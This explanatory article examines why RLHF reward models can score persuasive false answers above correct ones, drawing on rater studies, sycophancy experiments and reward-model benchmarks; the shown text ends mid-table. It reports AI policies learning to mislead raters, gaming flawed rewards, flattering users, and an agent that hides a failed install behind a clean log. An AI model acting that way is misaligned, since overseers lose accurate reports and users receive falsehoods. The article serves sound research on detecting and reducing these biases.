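# Why reward models can prefer convincing falsehoods, and whether adding factual checks helps

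## What does it mean for a reward model to favour convincing falsehoods?

A reward model is a program that takes in a question and an answer and returns a number predicting how much people would like the answer. Developers of chat assistants use it as a stand-in for human judgement because training requires scoring far more answers than people could read. They collect human verdicts on a sample of answers, fit a reward model to those verdicts, and then train the assistant to produce answers that the model scores highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard part of building chat assistants. But people sometimes mistake a well-argued wrong answer for a right one. A reward model fitted to their verdicts can make the same mistake, and an assistant trained on its scores may then produce more such answers. One family of remedies gives the reward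 model reference facts, or combines its score with a check of the answer's claims against evidence.

Suppose the question is "Which is the hottest planet in the solar system?" Answer A is "Mercury. As the planet closest to the Sun, it receives nearly seven times as much sunlight per square metre as Earth, and its daytime surface reaches about 430 °C, hot enough to melt lead." Answer B is "Venus, because its atmosphere traps heat." B is right because the surface of Venus stays at roughly 465 °C day and night. But every supporting detail in A is true and the explanation sounds convincing, so someone with only a minute and no reference book could easily pick A.

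Suppose the reward model also scores A above B. An application that generates several answers and shows the top-scoring one will then show A. Training will also make A more probable. Because it adjusts parameters that the assistant uses for every question, it may do the same for other answers that combine a firm claim, some figures and a tidy causal story.

### From comparisons to a trained assistant

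Most later work builds on a method from OpenAI, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team started with GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text. They hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, and the team used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) answered prompts from a set of 31,000 that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

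A comparison records little beyond which answer the rater preferred. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winning answer is often not correct in any absolute sense; it was only preferred to the alternatives shown, and all of the answers may have been wrong. Some projects let raters mark how strongly they prefer one answer on an eight-point scale, but reduce the mark to a win or loss before training. A rater who chose Mercury for its impressive figures and a rater who chose Venus after looking it up each contribute one win.

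To turn wins into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B equal to the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the Mercury answer scores 2.3 and the Venus answer 0.8, the difference is 1.5 and the predicted probability that a rater picks Mercury is about 0.82. Adding ten to both scores would not change that probability, so a score on its own does not measure accuracy.

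During training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. With the scores above, if the rater picks Mercury, the penalty is 0.20 and the scores barely change. If the rater picks Venus, the penalty is 1.70, and training raises the Venus score and lowers the Mercury score by a much larger amount. An answer's correctness affects the penalty only through its influence on the rater's choice.

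Once the reward model is fixed, the training of the policy looks for the π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer drawn from π, and π₀ is the policy before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has drifted from π₀. It is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under π to its probability under π₀. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. Developers include the penalty because the score is only a proxy. According to Lambert, when a policy is optimized too far against such a proxy, the score usually keeps rising while the quality of the answers peaks and then declines.

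The penalty does not specifically protect the truth. Lambert derives the exact form of the best policy under this objective, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Suppose the two planet answers are the only ones possible and the policy starts out answering Venus 80% of the time. With β at 3, the share of Mercury answers rises from 20% to 29%. With β at 1 it reaches 53%, and with β at 0.5 it reaches 83%. These percentages are only illustrative, because a real policy chooses among an enormous number of possible answers and training never lands exactly on the optimum. A heavier penalty makes the shift towards the higher-scoring falsehood smaller, but no positive value of β reverses it.

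Best-of-N sampling uses the same reward model without any training. The policy drafts N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. If each draft has a one-in-five chance of being the Mercury answer, and that answer always outscores the Venus answer, the user gets it 20% of the time when N is 1, 59% when N is 4 and 97% when N is 16. If the reward model ranked Venus first instead, the user would get the right answer more than 99% of the time with four drafts. Increasing N gives the scores more influence over which answer the user sees, so researchers vary it to find out what a reward model encourages. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, drew 32 answers per prompt and let the reward model behind Anthropic's assistant Claude 2 choose among 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32 of them, measuring the chosen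 answers at each step.

### Correctness, approval and score

People who speak of "the reward" in RLHF may mean any of three quantities, which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, keep apart:

- True correctness is what the developers want: whether the answer names the right planet, or whether the program works. Establishing it typically takes experts without a time limit, often several of them, which is too expensive for training at scale.
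- Human approval is the verdict of an individual rater, usually one in a hurry. It carries that rater's oversights and shortcuts with it.
- The learned score is the reward model's imitation of human approval, cheap enough to compute for every answer in a training run.

A reward model's score can differ from human approval, and people can approve of wrong answers. For example, a policy may learn to repeat a rare word because a quirk in how the reward model was fitted raises the score. Wen and colleagues regard this kind of failure as less harmful because anyone who reads the result will reject it. More human comparisons could also fix it. The Mercury answer is harder to deal with because the person whose job is to catch the error misses it. Collecting more judgments from people who make the same mistake would reinforce that mistake in the reward model.

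The distinction also affects how to read test results, because a test of whether people prefer a new version of an assistant measures approval rather than correctness. Wen and colleagues reported that RLHF raised approval while barely changing correctness, but ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* disputes the validity of their experiment.

For some tasks, developers can train models without relying on approval. A program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against tests, and training on such automatic checks is now a large, separate stage. Developers still use preference-based reward models for open-ended tasks, such as explanations, advice, summaries, and most of the factual questions people casually ask an assistant.

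### Sophistication bias

Sophistication bias is the tendency of a rater or a reward model to score a convincing but false answer above a correct one. A single pair in the wrong order is weak evidence of this tendency, because reward models make all sorts of mistakes and the error may be noise. Better evidence would be that such reversals become more common as the false answers become more persuasive, or that a polished false answer scores above the correct answer while a plain statement of the same falsehood scores below it.

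The literature has no settled name for this. Sharma and colleagues discuss it under sycophancy and find that both people and reward models sometimes prefer a convincingly written false answer to a correct one. *BiasScope* (2026), which describes an automated search for biases, lists an "accuracy bias", a preference for answers that look precise or detailed, even when the precision is wrong, over simpler correct ones. The closest term in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) is "style bias", the habit of rewarding a confident, authoritative tone when the content is incorrect. Both papers cover language-model judges, which are general-purpose models prompted to compare answers, and these biases may not be equally strong in reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) does cover reward models, and says that they treat confidence as a sign of quality and can score a hedged correct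 answer below a confident wrong one.

Wen and colleagues coined the term "U-Sophistry" for a change in the policy that its developers did not intend (hence the U). The policy becomes better at convincing people that it is right without becoming more correct. Sophistication bias, despite the similar name, is a bias in the person or model that does the scoring.

"Sophistication" here means persuasiveness from any source, not difficult vocabulary. The Mercury answer contains no word that a schoolchild would have to look up. An answer about Venus that mentions infrared opacity and a supercritical carbon dioxide atmosphere would be full of jargon but true. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) treats jargon, vagueness and list-like structure as separate biases, and finds that reward models favour jargon-heavy and vague answers more than people do.

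### Neighbouring faults

Hallucination is a fault in the answer, regardless of the score the answer receives. Ouyang and colleagues measured it on tasks such as summarising, where the output should contain only information from the input. For example, a summary that dates a Venus landing when the source passage gives no date would count as a hallucination. An answer can be convincing and false without hallucinating, as the Mercury answer is when it reaches a false conclusion without inventing any of its supporting facts. Many hallucinations, meanwhile, would convince nobody. The RLHF-trained models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Human approval is evidently quite informative about truth, which is part of why its failures are easy to overlook.

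Reward hacking is when a policy exploits a flawed reward, raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was supposed to measure. Wen and colleagues cite a boat in a racing game that circled and hit the same target repeatedly to collect points. Sophistication bias is one flaw a policy could exploit this way, but a reward model can have the bias even if nobody trains a policy against it.

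The most closely related bias is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. If adding "I'm fairly sure it's Mercury" to the question makes the bare reply "Yes, Mercury" outscore "Venus", the change comes from agreement, since the reply is no more persuasive than before. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) uses the word in this sense when it tests reward models on answers that are "flattering but wrong". *One Bias After Another* (2026) isolates the effect by keeping only questions on which the reward model scores the correct option highest when the user suggests nothing, then adding a suggestion to see how the scores change. Sophistication bias can occur even when the user gives no opinion.

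Agreement with the user and persuasive argument occur together in Sharma and colleagues' best-known test. The user states a misconception, and the false answer both endorses it and argues for it well, so the reward model's choices reflect some mixture of agreement and persuasion. Flattery is a less likely explanation for the human choices in that test, because the crowd-workers who compared the answers were not the users who held the misconception.

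Length bias is a preference for longer answers whether or not the extra words help. A reward model with this bias scores three paragraphs of planetary history ending in "Venus" above the single word "Venus", even though both answers are correct. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), both reward models and language-model judges have this bias. Some preference for length is legitimate, because longer answers often contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that the relation between length and score flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the planet example, answer A is several times longer than answer B, so a reward model that picked it might be responding to length alone. A proper test of sophistication bias has to compare answers of similar length.

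Even with careful pairs, the faults may not separate cleanly inside a reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* summarises work by Beigi and colleagues (2026), who found that answers exploiting length and answers exploiting sycophancy occupy nearly the same regions of a reward model's internal representations. A detector they trained on one kind of exploit also worked on the other, and a policy they optimised to exploit only one bias also came to exploit the other more.

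## Why do human raters reward persuasive errors, and how does a reward model inherit the habit?

A rater can tell from the first line whether an answer sounds confident. To check a claim that Venus is hotter than Mercury, the rater has to search for surface temperatures and read another page, and a long answer can contain a dozen such claims. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the facts in single sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini. The raters checked about 25 sentences an hour, and about 14 an hour in later rounds, which used only sentences that the team's AI checker was unsure about.

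People who score whole answers work much faster. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers 30 pence to give each of two answers an overall score. Median earnings were more than £13 an hour, so the typical rater spent less than a minute and a half on the pair. At the Gemini raters' pace, that is too little time to check one sentence. A rater with so little time has good reason to judge by what is immediately visible. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) observed that academic evaluators relied more on surface cues as the material grew denser, but the study is weak evidence because it had only three evaluators.

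### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues began by asking how much factual errors affect an overall score. They collected 900 answers, some from four language models and some from human-written references, to three kinds of request: summarise a news article, write a product description, or explain how to do something. One group of crowdworkers checked every answer for ten kinds of error:

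- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting outside a chatbot's role
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring the requested format
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresenting the material in the request, which the researchers call inconsistency
- self-contradiction

This group had instructions to check facts with Google or Wikipedia. A separate group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

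The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusals lowered it the most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, probably because they occurred in fewer than 1% of answers.

As an attention check, the team sometimes showed an answer under the wrong question. Raters scored the misplaced answer lower than its partner more than 97% of the time, so they were evidently reading. But they also marked misplaced answers as containing more factual errors, although moving an answer does not make its statements less true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early impression of an answer and that this affects how they judge each fault.

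If a bad impression makes people see errors that are not there, a good impression might hide real ones. To test this, the team generated 1,500 new answers from five models, using hidden instructions to vary the style. The instructions asked for an authoritative, persuasive tone, a cautious, uncertain tone, short words, as if to a child, or long words and technical terms. Some answers had no style instruction. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated overall quality, marked errors, and judged how assertive and complex each answer was. Because changing the style might also change the number of actual errors, the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which the crowdworkers and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding refusals.

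| Style requested | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers missed errors in every style, but they missed far more in the assertive answers, where they marked about one error for every eleven the researchers found. They also thought the cautious answers were the most error-prone of the five sets, although the researchers found the fewest errors there. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

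Complex language did not have this effect. Crowdworkers' error estimates hardly differed between simple and complex answers, and the researchers found fewer errors in the complex ones.

The researchers' figures are rough. With 300 answers across five styles, each style has about 60, so the difference between 25.0% and 18.6% is about four answers. The researchers also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. The larger gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is harder to explain by either problem.

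The effort of looking things up can explain only part of this. Raters can spot repetition without looking anything up, yet crowdworkers marked it in 1.2% of assertive answers, while the researchers marked it in 10.5%. For inconsistency, which raters can check by comparing the answer with the request, crowdworkers marked 2.6% and the researchers 19.3%. A confident tone seems to make people read less critically, as well as less inclined to search.

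Having raters search for errors before they give an overall score is a simple partial remedy. In the same data, crowdworkers who did this gave scores that followed the errors more closely than did people who gave only a score.

### Do raters reward assertiveness itself?

Across the 1,500 answers, overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity (1 would be a perfect straight-line relation). These correlations don't show that an assertive tone caused the higher scores. A model may hedge less when it has a full answer to give, so quality could produce the assertiveness. The questionnaire also asked how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and an answer can be persuasive because it is good. The two style ratings also overlapped, since people tended to judge simply worded answers as less assertive.

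The hidden instructions come closer to testing whether tone causes higher ratings. Answers written under the assertive instruction scored slightly higher for quality, and those written under the cautious instruction scored lowest. But the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters in the first experiment penalized refusals more than any other fault, so refusals may explain some of the low scores. The evidence that an assertive tone hides errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that raters like that tone for its own sake.

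Hosking and colleagues also found that, at the same level of rated quality, Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had been trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which had not. They call this result preliminary because the two models differ in many other ways. It does show that an answer can earn a high score without sounding as assertive.

### More recent measurements

In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) measured how many errors careful readers catch in medical answers. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. Medical professionals, students training for medical professions, and AI researchers first checked the answers section by section. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source to guide them. OpenAI's GPT-5 then looked for errors too, and Cecil and Freedman sent contested sections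 to medical experts and to fact-checkers for a ruling.

An individual first reader caught about 21% of the errors that the medical experts confirmed and 20% of those that the fact-checkers confirmed. All three groups of readers missed most of the errors. Some of the errors were serious, since the experts' initial verdict was "major error" in 35% of their judgements.

Readers' overall accuracy ratings were also a weak guide to errors, with a correlation of only −0.39 with the share of an answer's sections that contained one. Of the answers that had three or more sections and received the top accuracy rating, most had at least one faulty section. This matters for reward models because a preference label is also a judgement of the whole answer.

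The 20% figure could be too low. The experts read the comments from GPT-5 and the first readers before reaching a verdict, so a persuasive but mistaken comment could have swayed them. They also counted some faults, such as bad citations, that the first readers weren't told to look for. But the experts did not see most of the errors that both people and GPT-5 missed, which would make the first readers look better than they were. The study did not vary tone, so it is evidence about how often people notice errors, but not about what distracts them.

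### Does AI assistance help raters?

If checking takes a lot of effort, an AI system that does some of the work might help. Jain and colleagues tested this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, each with a reference verdict from high-quality raters. Ordinary raters working alone agreed with the reference 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of several raters raised this to 80.6%. An AI checker that searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict agreed with it 87.7% of the time.

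The AI checker correctly judged 60.5% of the 280 sentences where it was least confident, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Sending only those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

The team then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI checker's output. On the 280 difficult sentences, only the raters who saw search results and selected quotes, without a verdict, did significantly better than raters working alone. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, these raters scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When it was wrong, they did no worse than unassisted raters (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. With evidence-only help and majority voting on the difficult sentences,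 accuracy on the whole set rose to 91.3%.

In a later round, after more practice, the raters scored 82.7% on the full set without help. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on questions from nine datasets covering general knowledge, long documents and deception detection. On the questions where OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident, participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but their 5.3-point gain on questions it got wrong was not statistically significant. Participants also tended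 to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct. The comparison used only 122 questions, and none of the participants were recruited as experts.

Quotations and search results make a claim easier to check, while a verdict with an explanation gives the rater a second persuasive text to check. This difference would explain the results of both studies, and it suggests that help for raters should provide evidence without a verdict.

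### From missed errors to a biased score

A simple calculation shows how missed errors can turn into a preference for falsehood. Suppose raters compare a plain correct answer with a polished false one. A rater notices the error with probability q, and a rater who notices it always chooses the correct answer. A rater who misses it chooses the polished answer 80% of the time. The probability that the false answer wins is then:

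P(false wins) = 0.8 × (1 − q)

This is more than one half when q is below 0.375. So the false answer wins most comparisons if raters notice fewer than 37.5% of the errors, even though no rater chooses an answer they know to be false.

If raters notice 30% of errors, the false answer wins 56% of comparisons. A Bradley-Terry reward model that reproduces this rate must score the false answer higher by ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. Training magnifies this small gap. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, the best policy under Lambert's formula multiplies the odds of the false answer by e^(0.24/0.1), or about 11. A policy that initially gave the two answers equally often would end up giving the false one about 11 times as often as the correct one.

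The next table repeats the calculation for other noticing rates, again with β at 0.1 and even starting odds.

| Errors noticed | False answer wins | Score gap in its favour | False answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 0.94 | 99.99% |
| 20% | 64% | 0.58 | 99.7% |
| 30% | 56% | 0.24 | 92% |
| 37.5% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 45% | 44% | −0.24 | 8% |
| 60% | 32% | −0.75 | 0.05% |

Raters' choices change gradually down the table, but the trained policy goes from almost always giving the false answer to almost always giving the correct one. With β at 0.1, training raises the odds in the raters' votes to the tenth power, so even a slight majority becomes a near-certainty. This also favours correct answers once raters notice enough errors.

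The final rate also depends on how often the policy gave the false answer before training. If it did so 10% of the time, multiplying the odds by 11 would raise the rate to 55%. A starting rate of 1% would rise to 10%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. Divide all the answers a policy might give into those with some undesirable property and those without it. Let p be the share with the property before training. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over those answers, m₀ the average over the others, and Z the average over all of them. At the optimum, the share changes by:

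p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

The undesirable share therefore grows exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. (The paper instead defines β as the inverse of the penalty.) The researchers apply the formula to agreement with a user's false belief, but it holds for any yes-or-no property, including being both convincing and false. Because of the exponential, a few answers with extremely high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones, so training can increase the share of convincing falsehoods even if the reward model scores them lower on average. If the policy almost never gives such answers before training, p(1 − p) is close to zero and the change is usually small.

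### How realistic are the assumptions?

The 80% figure is invented. Sharma and colleagues found that crowd-workers sometimes choose a well-written falsehood, but the rate surely varies with the question and the writing. If raters who missed the error chose the false answer only 60% of the time, it would win most comparisons only if raters noticed fewer than about 17% of errors. Even if they chose it every time, the correct answer would still win most comparisons, under the other assumptions, as long as raters noticed more than half of the errors.

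The noticing rate among Cecil and Freedman's readers was about 20%, well below 37.5%, but they examined one answer at a time. Someone who sees "Mercury" beside "Venus" knows that at least one is wrong, and may be more likely to check. The calculation treats noticing as independent of polish, whereas Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that an assertive tone lowers the noticing rate, which would make the problem worse. It also assumes that raters never imagine errors in correct answers, that the reward model reproduces their choices exactly, and that training reaches the best possible policy.

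A real reward model also has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it must learn from features that recur across many comparisons, such as polish. When both answers are correct, raters who are swayed by polish will still tend to choose the more polished one, so even comparisons without errors teach the reward model to favour polish. Only comparisons in which a rater noticed an error teach it to penalise falsehood. However, developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already absorbed many facts. The reward model might therefore learn a broader preference for true statements from the errors that raters catch and apply it to errors they miss, but this has to be measured.

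### Why more labels do not help

Collecting more comparisons reduces random error but reinforces a mistake that most raters share. In the example, where the false answer wins 56% of comparisons, a majority of 11 independent raters would prefer it 66% of the time, a majority of 101 raters 89% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 raters more than 99.9% of the time.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for raters who see only part of what happened. In its model, raters form a belief about the hidden part and choose the outcome that seems better under that belief, while the training procedure assumes they saw everything. Even with infinitely many comparisons, the policy RLHF counts as optimal is the one whose results look best to the raters. In one example, an AI assistant fails to install some software and hides the error message. A user who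 sees a clean log and assumes all went well will prefer this to an honest report of failure.

The proof concerns things that raters cannot see, but a fact they could look up and don't, such as the temperature of Venus, has no more influence on their choice than a hidden one. According to the paper, developers who know what raters assume about the things they did not see can include this in the reward model's training, and in some cases recover what the raters really wanted. In other cases, no number of comparisons can resolve the ambiguity.

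Combining several raters' judgments by majority vote can help when most of them are right, as they were about most sentences in Jain and colleagues' study, where voting improved accuracy. Voting would make the result worse on a question that fools most people. Developers could instead ask three raters to report any error they find, and reject an answer if even one reports an error. If each rater independently notices 30% of errors, together they will catch 66%, well above the 37.5% threshold. Someone would still have to verify the reports. Medical experts upheld 87% of the errors that Cecil and Freedman's first readers flagged, and fact-checkers upheld 75%.

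### Gaps in the reward model's own knowledge

Perfect labels would not remove the problem entirely, because a reward model also has to score claims about things its underlying language model never learned. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) hypothesized that a model facing an unfamiliar question falls back on a blind guess that resembles the labels it saw on unfamiliar examples during training.

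Researchers trained small reward models, built on Llama 2 7B, to predict whether an answer to a quiz or exam question was correct. In one version, they labelled every unfamiliar training example "correct", and in another they labelled them all "incorrect". Familiar examples were split evenly between the two labels in both versions. On unfamiliar test questions, the reward models tended to predict "correct" in the first version and "incorrect" in the second, regardless of whether the answer was right.

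Kang and colleagues argue that scoring a claim too high does more damage than scoring it too low. If the reward model scores a false claim too high, training encourages the policy to make more claims like it, whereas a claim scored too low is left out, which loses some information but adds no falsehood. They therefore propose "conservative" reward models, which avoid giving high scores to unfamiliar material.

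To build one, they took answers written by Llama 2, the base model they would then train as the reward model. Llama 2's answers on subjects it knows little about are mostly wrong, so the unfamiliar training examples mostly receive low scores. The standard reward model in their comparison was trained on answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which knew more than Llama 2. Those answers included correct claims that Llama 2 could not recognise as correct, and training on them taught the reward model to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general.

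An automatic checker called FActScore labelled both sets of answers by breaking each one into separate facts and comparing them with retrieved sources. The researchers gave two points for each true fact and subtracted three for each false one. The labels used no human preferences, so any overestimate came from the reward model's ignorance, not from raters' taste for polish. On unfamiliar subjects, the standard model overestimated scores by a wide margin, but the conservative model did not.

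The researchers then used each reward model to train a policy to write biographies and film and book plot summaries. This table gives the average share of claims in each policy's writing that were true.

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of reference texts only | 47% | 45% |
| Plus RL with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Plus RL with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

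The policies trained with the two reward models produced about the same number of true facts, so most of the improvement came from making fewer false claims. The experiment covered two narrow tasks and one small model. FActScore supplied both the training labels and the final results, so any kinds of errors it misses would affect both.

Raters are least able to spot errors on unfamiliar subjects, so their choices there probably depend most on tone. A reward model trained on those choices could learn to rely on tone when it, too, lacks the facts, which would compound the raters' bias.

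## How often do reward models score a false answer above a true one?

The rate depends mostly on where the false answers come from. On ordinary factual questions, a leading reward model scores a given wrong answer above the correct one between 5% and 15% of the time. When the wrong answers are long and well formatted and the correct ones are plain, several reward models score the wrong answer higher at least about half the time. Rates are highest for false answers that a model wrote to deceive and that researchers then selected from thousands of drafts.

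### Truth and agreement in human choices

Sharma and colleagues ran the first direct test in 2023. They began with the human choices that reward models learn from, using 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, judged which answer in each pair showed more of 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness, an authoritative tone, or agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen when the other features are equal.

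The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. More truthful answers were more likely to be chosen, and so were answers that matched the user's views. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreeing with the user and sounding authoritative could offset the disadvantage of being false.

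GPT-4 judged truthfulness from the text of the answers. If a false answer convinced GPT-4, the analysis counted it as truthful, so the estimated effect of truthfulness is partly an effect of seeming truthful.

### The misconceptions test

The team then tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They assembled 266 misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and from a podcast on health myths. GPT-4 generated the rest, which one researcher checked using web searches and GPT-4. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment.

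The researchers asked Claude 2 whether each claim was true or false, then used the probability it gave to "true" to sort the claims into eight difficulty levels of about 33 each. The easiest level includes the claim that climate change is a hoax, and the hardest includes the claims that the Sun is yellow when viewed from space and that all rocks are solid. Claude 2 gave 76% of the claims less than a 1% chance of being true, so a model with the same knowledge should have had little trouble identifying the claims in about six of the eight levels as false.

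The reward model scored three types of answer:

- A bare correction was one of three sentences written by the researchers, such as "I don't think that's right." The comparison used whichever of the three scored highest.
- An explained correction was a paragraph refuting the misconception, written by a version of Claude 1.3 that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful.
- A sycophantic answer was a paragraph supporting the misconception. The same version of Claude 1.3 wrote it under instructions to deceive people subtly and persuasively. It produced 4,096 drafts, and the researchers kept the one that scored highest on the reward model used to train that version of Claude.

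The Claude 2 reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that included an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

For each pair, five crowdworkers compared the sycophantic answer with the explained correction. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the difficulty rose. Their instructions were not to check facts elsewhere, so the result shows how well people can judge two arguments from their own knowledge. Raters with time to search might do better.

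### Choosing among thousands of drafts

In another experiment, the helpful-only Claude 1.3 again wrote the drafts, 4,096 for each misconception. It was instructed to deceive, but some of its drafts refuted the misconception anyway. The Claude 2 reward model picked the highest-scoring draft, and Claude 2 then checked whether that draft refuted the misconception.

On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the drafts the reward model chose were sycophantic. An ideal scorer, which always picks a truthful draft if there is one, would have chosen sycophantic drafts only about 25% of the time. So a truthful draft was available for about 75% of these misconceptions, and the reward model picked one in roughly a third of those cases.

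Using the reward model to select drafts still produced more truthful answers on average than selecting them at random. The reward model tended to score truthful drafts higher, but this tendency was too weak to pick them out reliably from so many persuasive false ones. The truthful drafts may also have been rare or poorly argued, because the model that wrote them was meant to write false ones.

The researchers also tried the same reward model with a short exchange placed before the conversation, in which the user asks for an analysis of factual accuracy that ignores what the user believes, and the assistant agrees. The reward model then chose truthful drafts somewhat more often, but still fell well short of the ideal scorer.

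The added exchange contained no facts about the misconceptions, so the reward model must already have had some relevant information that its ordinary scores did not fully reflect. Gaps in knowledge, like those Kang and colleagues studied, cannot explain this part of the problem.

The added exchange also helped in tests that involved no instruction to deceive. These measured whether the chosen answer praised an argument because the user liked it, adopted a wrong answer the user had suggested, or repeated the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. As the ordinary reward model was given more answers to choose from, up to 32, it less often chose one that adopted the user's wrong answer or repeated the mistake about the poem. But its choices were consistently more sycophantic than those of the version prompted to value truth.

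During reinforcement learning against this reward model, Claude 2 increasingly gave biased praise and repeated users' mistakes about poems. It already did both before this stage, so earlier training must also have contributed.

### Why these are not everyday error rates

The 95% and 45% figures don't measure how often a reward model gets an ordinary question wrong, because each draft tested was the highest-scoring of 4,096. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top score will typically be about 3.6 standard deviations above the average. A different reward model selected the draft, but it came from the same company as the one under test and probably had similar preferences. The paper describes no comparable selection for the corrections.

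Another problem with the 95% figure is that the bare corrections do not say what is wrong with the claim. People have good reason to find "That seems wrong to me" unhelpful, and a reward model that favours longer or more informative answers would also have scored such replies low. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer because both answers are paragraphs that make an argument.

That comparison is less precise because the hardest level has only 33 claims, so sampling error alone could move the 45% figure by about 17 points in either direction. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. Those would tend to fall in the hardest level, because the team ranked claims by Claude 2's estimate of how likely they were to be true. Many doctors would partly defend one claim in that level, that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease.

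The researchers selected answers this way to approximate what a highly capable but sycophantic model might say. Reinforcement learning also searches for high-scoring answers, so the results are better evidence of what a policy might find under strong optimization pressure than of the answers it gives before training.

### RewardBench 2 and ordinary questions

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a better estimate for everyday use. It tests reward models in six areas, including factuality. The 475 factuality questions come from real conversations with chatbots, and most of the benchmark's questions were previously unpublished. Each factuality question has one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones. A reward model gets the question right if it scores the accurate answer highest, so guessing would earn 25%.

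Nine language models wrote the answers. Some answers were natural, meaning the model just responded to the question and any mistakes were its own. For others, the researchers instructed the model to include subtle factual errors. GPT-4o then labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate. The researchers grouped the answers into sets of four, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate answer in each set. They discarded the sets on which GPT-4o and Claude disagreed, about 30%, and spot-checked examples themselves.

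The table lists some of the paper's highest factuality scores and a lower score from a well-known general-purpose model. It also includes language-model judges for comparison.

| Model | Type | Factuality |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5 72B) | Judge | 87.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Reward model | 84.6% |
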